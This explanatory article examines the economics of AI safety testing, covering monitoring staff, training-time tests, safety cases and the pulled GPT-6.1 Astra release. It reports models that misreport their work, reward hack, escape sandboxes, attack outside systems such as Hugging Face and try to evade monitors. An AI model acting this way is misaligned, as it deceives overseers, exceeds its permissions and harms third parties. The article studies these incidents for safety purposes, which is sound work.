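Monitoring also takes staff time. For its most serious alerts, OpenAI pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Keeping one person from each team on call around the clock takes 504 hours a week, the working hours of more than 12 people, although staff on call can do other work while they wait. The monitors also need testing, and in October OpenAI described testing them against recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by agents to evade or disable them, according to Business Standard.

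Good records make later reviews cheaper. The SC Media commentary recommends that testers keep a dated record of every run, listing the environment version, network rules and model safeguards. A tester who discovers a fault months later could then tell each customer which results the fault affects. Without such records, staff have to reconstruct what happened from logs that may have expired.

Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. It has added tests for this behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. OpenAI built a similar test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Each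 new test raises *a*, the cost of running the automated suite, for every later model.

Stronger models can create more work even when containment holds. While testing Astra on 20 recently disclosed software flaws, OpenAI found that the model had also discovered and used two that were previously unknown. The company then had to report them to the software's maintainers.

### Why developers test during training

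Testing before release protects the public from a finished model, but not from one that does damage while its developer is still training or testing it. Axios quoted Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, as writing after the Hugging Face attack that "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". He argued that a capable, misaligned model would already cause harm during training or internal tests. Some evaluators therefore want outsiders to test models during training instead of just before a launch.

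The attack on Hugging Face supports Hobbhahn's argument well, because the models escaped from an environment that OpenAI had meant to seal. The incidents at Irregular support it less, since properly configured isolation would probably have prevented them. In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, it said the models were also at fault, because they explained away evidence that the systems were real and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

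Testing during training can also save money by catching a fault early. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to reward hack, that is, to earn rewards without doing the task as intended. The company discarded three days of training, returned to an earlier checkpoint and changed the training environments. It had not detected reward hacking in the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet until late in training.

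Developers can test the training environments as well as the model. Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could check them, so in April it stopped changing them for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use, including broken tasks and ways to cheat.

To find out how much such flaws matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other companies' systems. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that flawed environments can produce dangerous behaviour, but training on 80 of them together provides little evidence about the effect of a few that get past ordinary checks. Some do get past, partly because Anthropic's reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

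Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan agrees that earlier testing, tighter sandboxes and better monitoring all help, but told Axios that they don't solve the underlying problem, which is that people find it hard to securely contain something much smarter than they are. Unfinished models also have to be contained during tests, so testing earlier doesn't avoid the expense of containment.

### A safety case before training continues

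On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. OpenAI's proposal would require the argument earlier, while the model is still in training.

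OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that developers will struggle to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, partly because each more capable model may behave in unexpected new ways. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and banned live internet access during frontier training.

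A safety case has to cover training, containment and monitoring. Staff look for flawed training tasks, track whether the model recognises tests, and use checkpoints from the run to attack the sandbox. They also keep tamper-proof records of the model's actions. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that these guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so a model still needs separate checks before employees or customers use it.

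Someone from another team then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and independently estimating the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any of them can veto the run. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜 expects the process to lengthen training and raise compliance costs.

Written arguments come from people who want to proceed, a weakness the dissent report addresses. But the reviewers described in OpenAI's guidelines still work for a company that loses money when a run stops. The guidelines also call for auditors to have enough access to check the case, and the embedded evaluators who joined the company in November could do some of that work.

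### When testing each run costs more

If a developer has to justify each training run, its testing costs depend on the number of runs and checkpoints as well as the number of releases. Testing during training saves money if the wasted training it prevents would have cost more than the extra tests.

Suppose a training run costs *T* and the full set of tests at the end costs *E*. The developer runs its automated suite, at a cost of *a*, on each of *k* evenly spaced checkpoints. Let *p* be the chance that the run develops a serious fault and *q* the share of such faults that the early tests catch. A fault found at the end means repeating the whole run and the final tests, while a fault found at a checkpoint means repeating only the training since the previous one. The extra tests then save money if:

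*p·q·(T + E − T/k) > k·a*

In the invented units used earlier, *E* is 5.5 and *a* is 0.5. Suppose the run costs 40 and the developer tests ten checkpoints, which costs 5 in total.

| Cost of the run (*T*) | Share of faults caught early (*q*) | Chance of a fault at which early tests break even |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | All | 12% |
| 40 | Half | 24% |
| 5 | All | 50% |

Early testing is therefore easiest to justify on a large run with a substantial risk of failure. On a small update, the developer may do better to test only the finished model and retrain it if necessary. This calculation leaves out harm done during training, which is Hobbhahn's main concern. Even a small chance of another attack like the one on Hugging Face could justify tests that use more computing than they save.

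The number of safety cases can also be higher or lower than the number of releases. If each case costs 4 units and a company writes one for each of eight releases, it pays 32. If the eight releases come from three training runs and each run needs one case, it pays 12. If the company does 20 runs that each need a case, many of them experiments that never become products, it pays 80. A company saves money by developing several variants from one run, though it still has to test each variant's safeguards.

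### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI pulled GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal test results. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways, as quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

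OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 in October. Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, 17 to 47 days after the planned launch, depending on the October date. In the meantime, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

OpenAI lost only part of what it had spent on GPT-6.1. It hoped to reuse the pretrained base model for further reinforcement learning, and it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. Sam Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since users would not have liked the model. The main losses were probably the later training, the staff time and any extra income an improved model would have brought in. OpenAI has not put a figure on them.

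GPT-6.1 also shows the danger of reusing evidence about an earlier model's behaviour. At the start of September, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date. If the company had assumed that a close successor would behave at least as well, it could have skipped the tests that revealed the problem.

Final tests are still necessary when a developer also tests during training. OpenAI had announced in August that it required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, yet GPT-6.1 got as far as a planned release. The early checks may have missed the problem, or much of the training may have come before the new rules. In either case, the developer has to pay for both sets of tests.

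### Common thresholds

OpenAI says that pausing its training put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it paused without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, have proposed common rules, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Each company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient whenever its models were about to pass a set level of ability. If every company had to stop for the same checks, a careful one would fall less far behind. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the rules.

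Under such a system, the number of major assessments would depend on how fast models improve. A company could release several models below the next threshold without another major assessment, but would still have to measure each one to know it was below.

OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A developer can calculate it for any checkpoint without hiring experts or running long agent tests. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that figures from different companies are hard to compare and that perplexity does not reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at hacking without its perplexity changing, so developers would still need the more expensive tests to detect the improvement.
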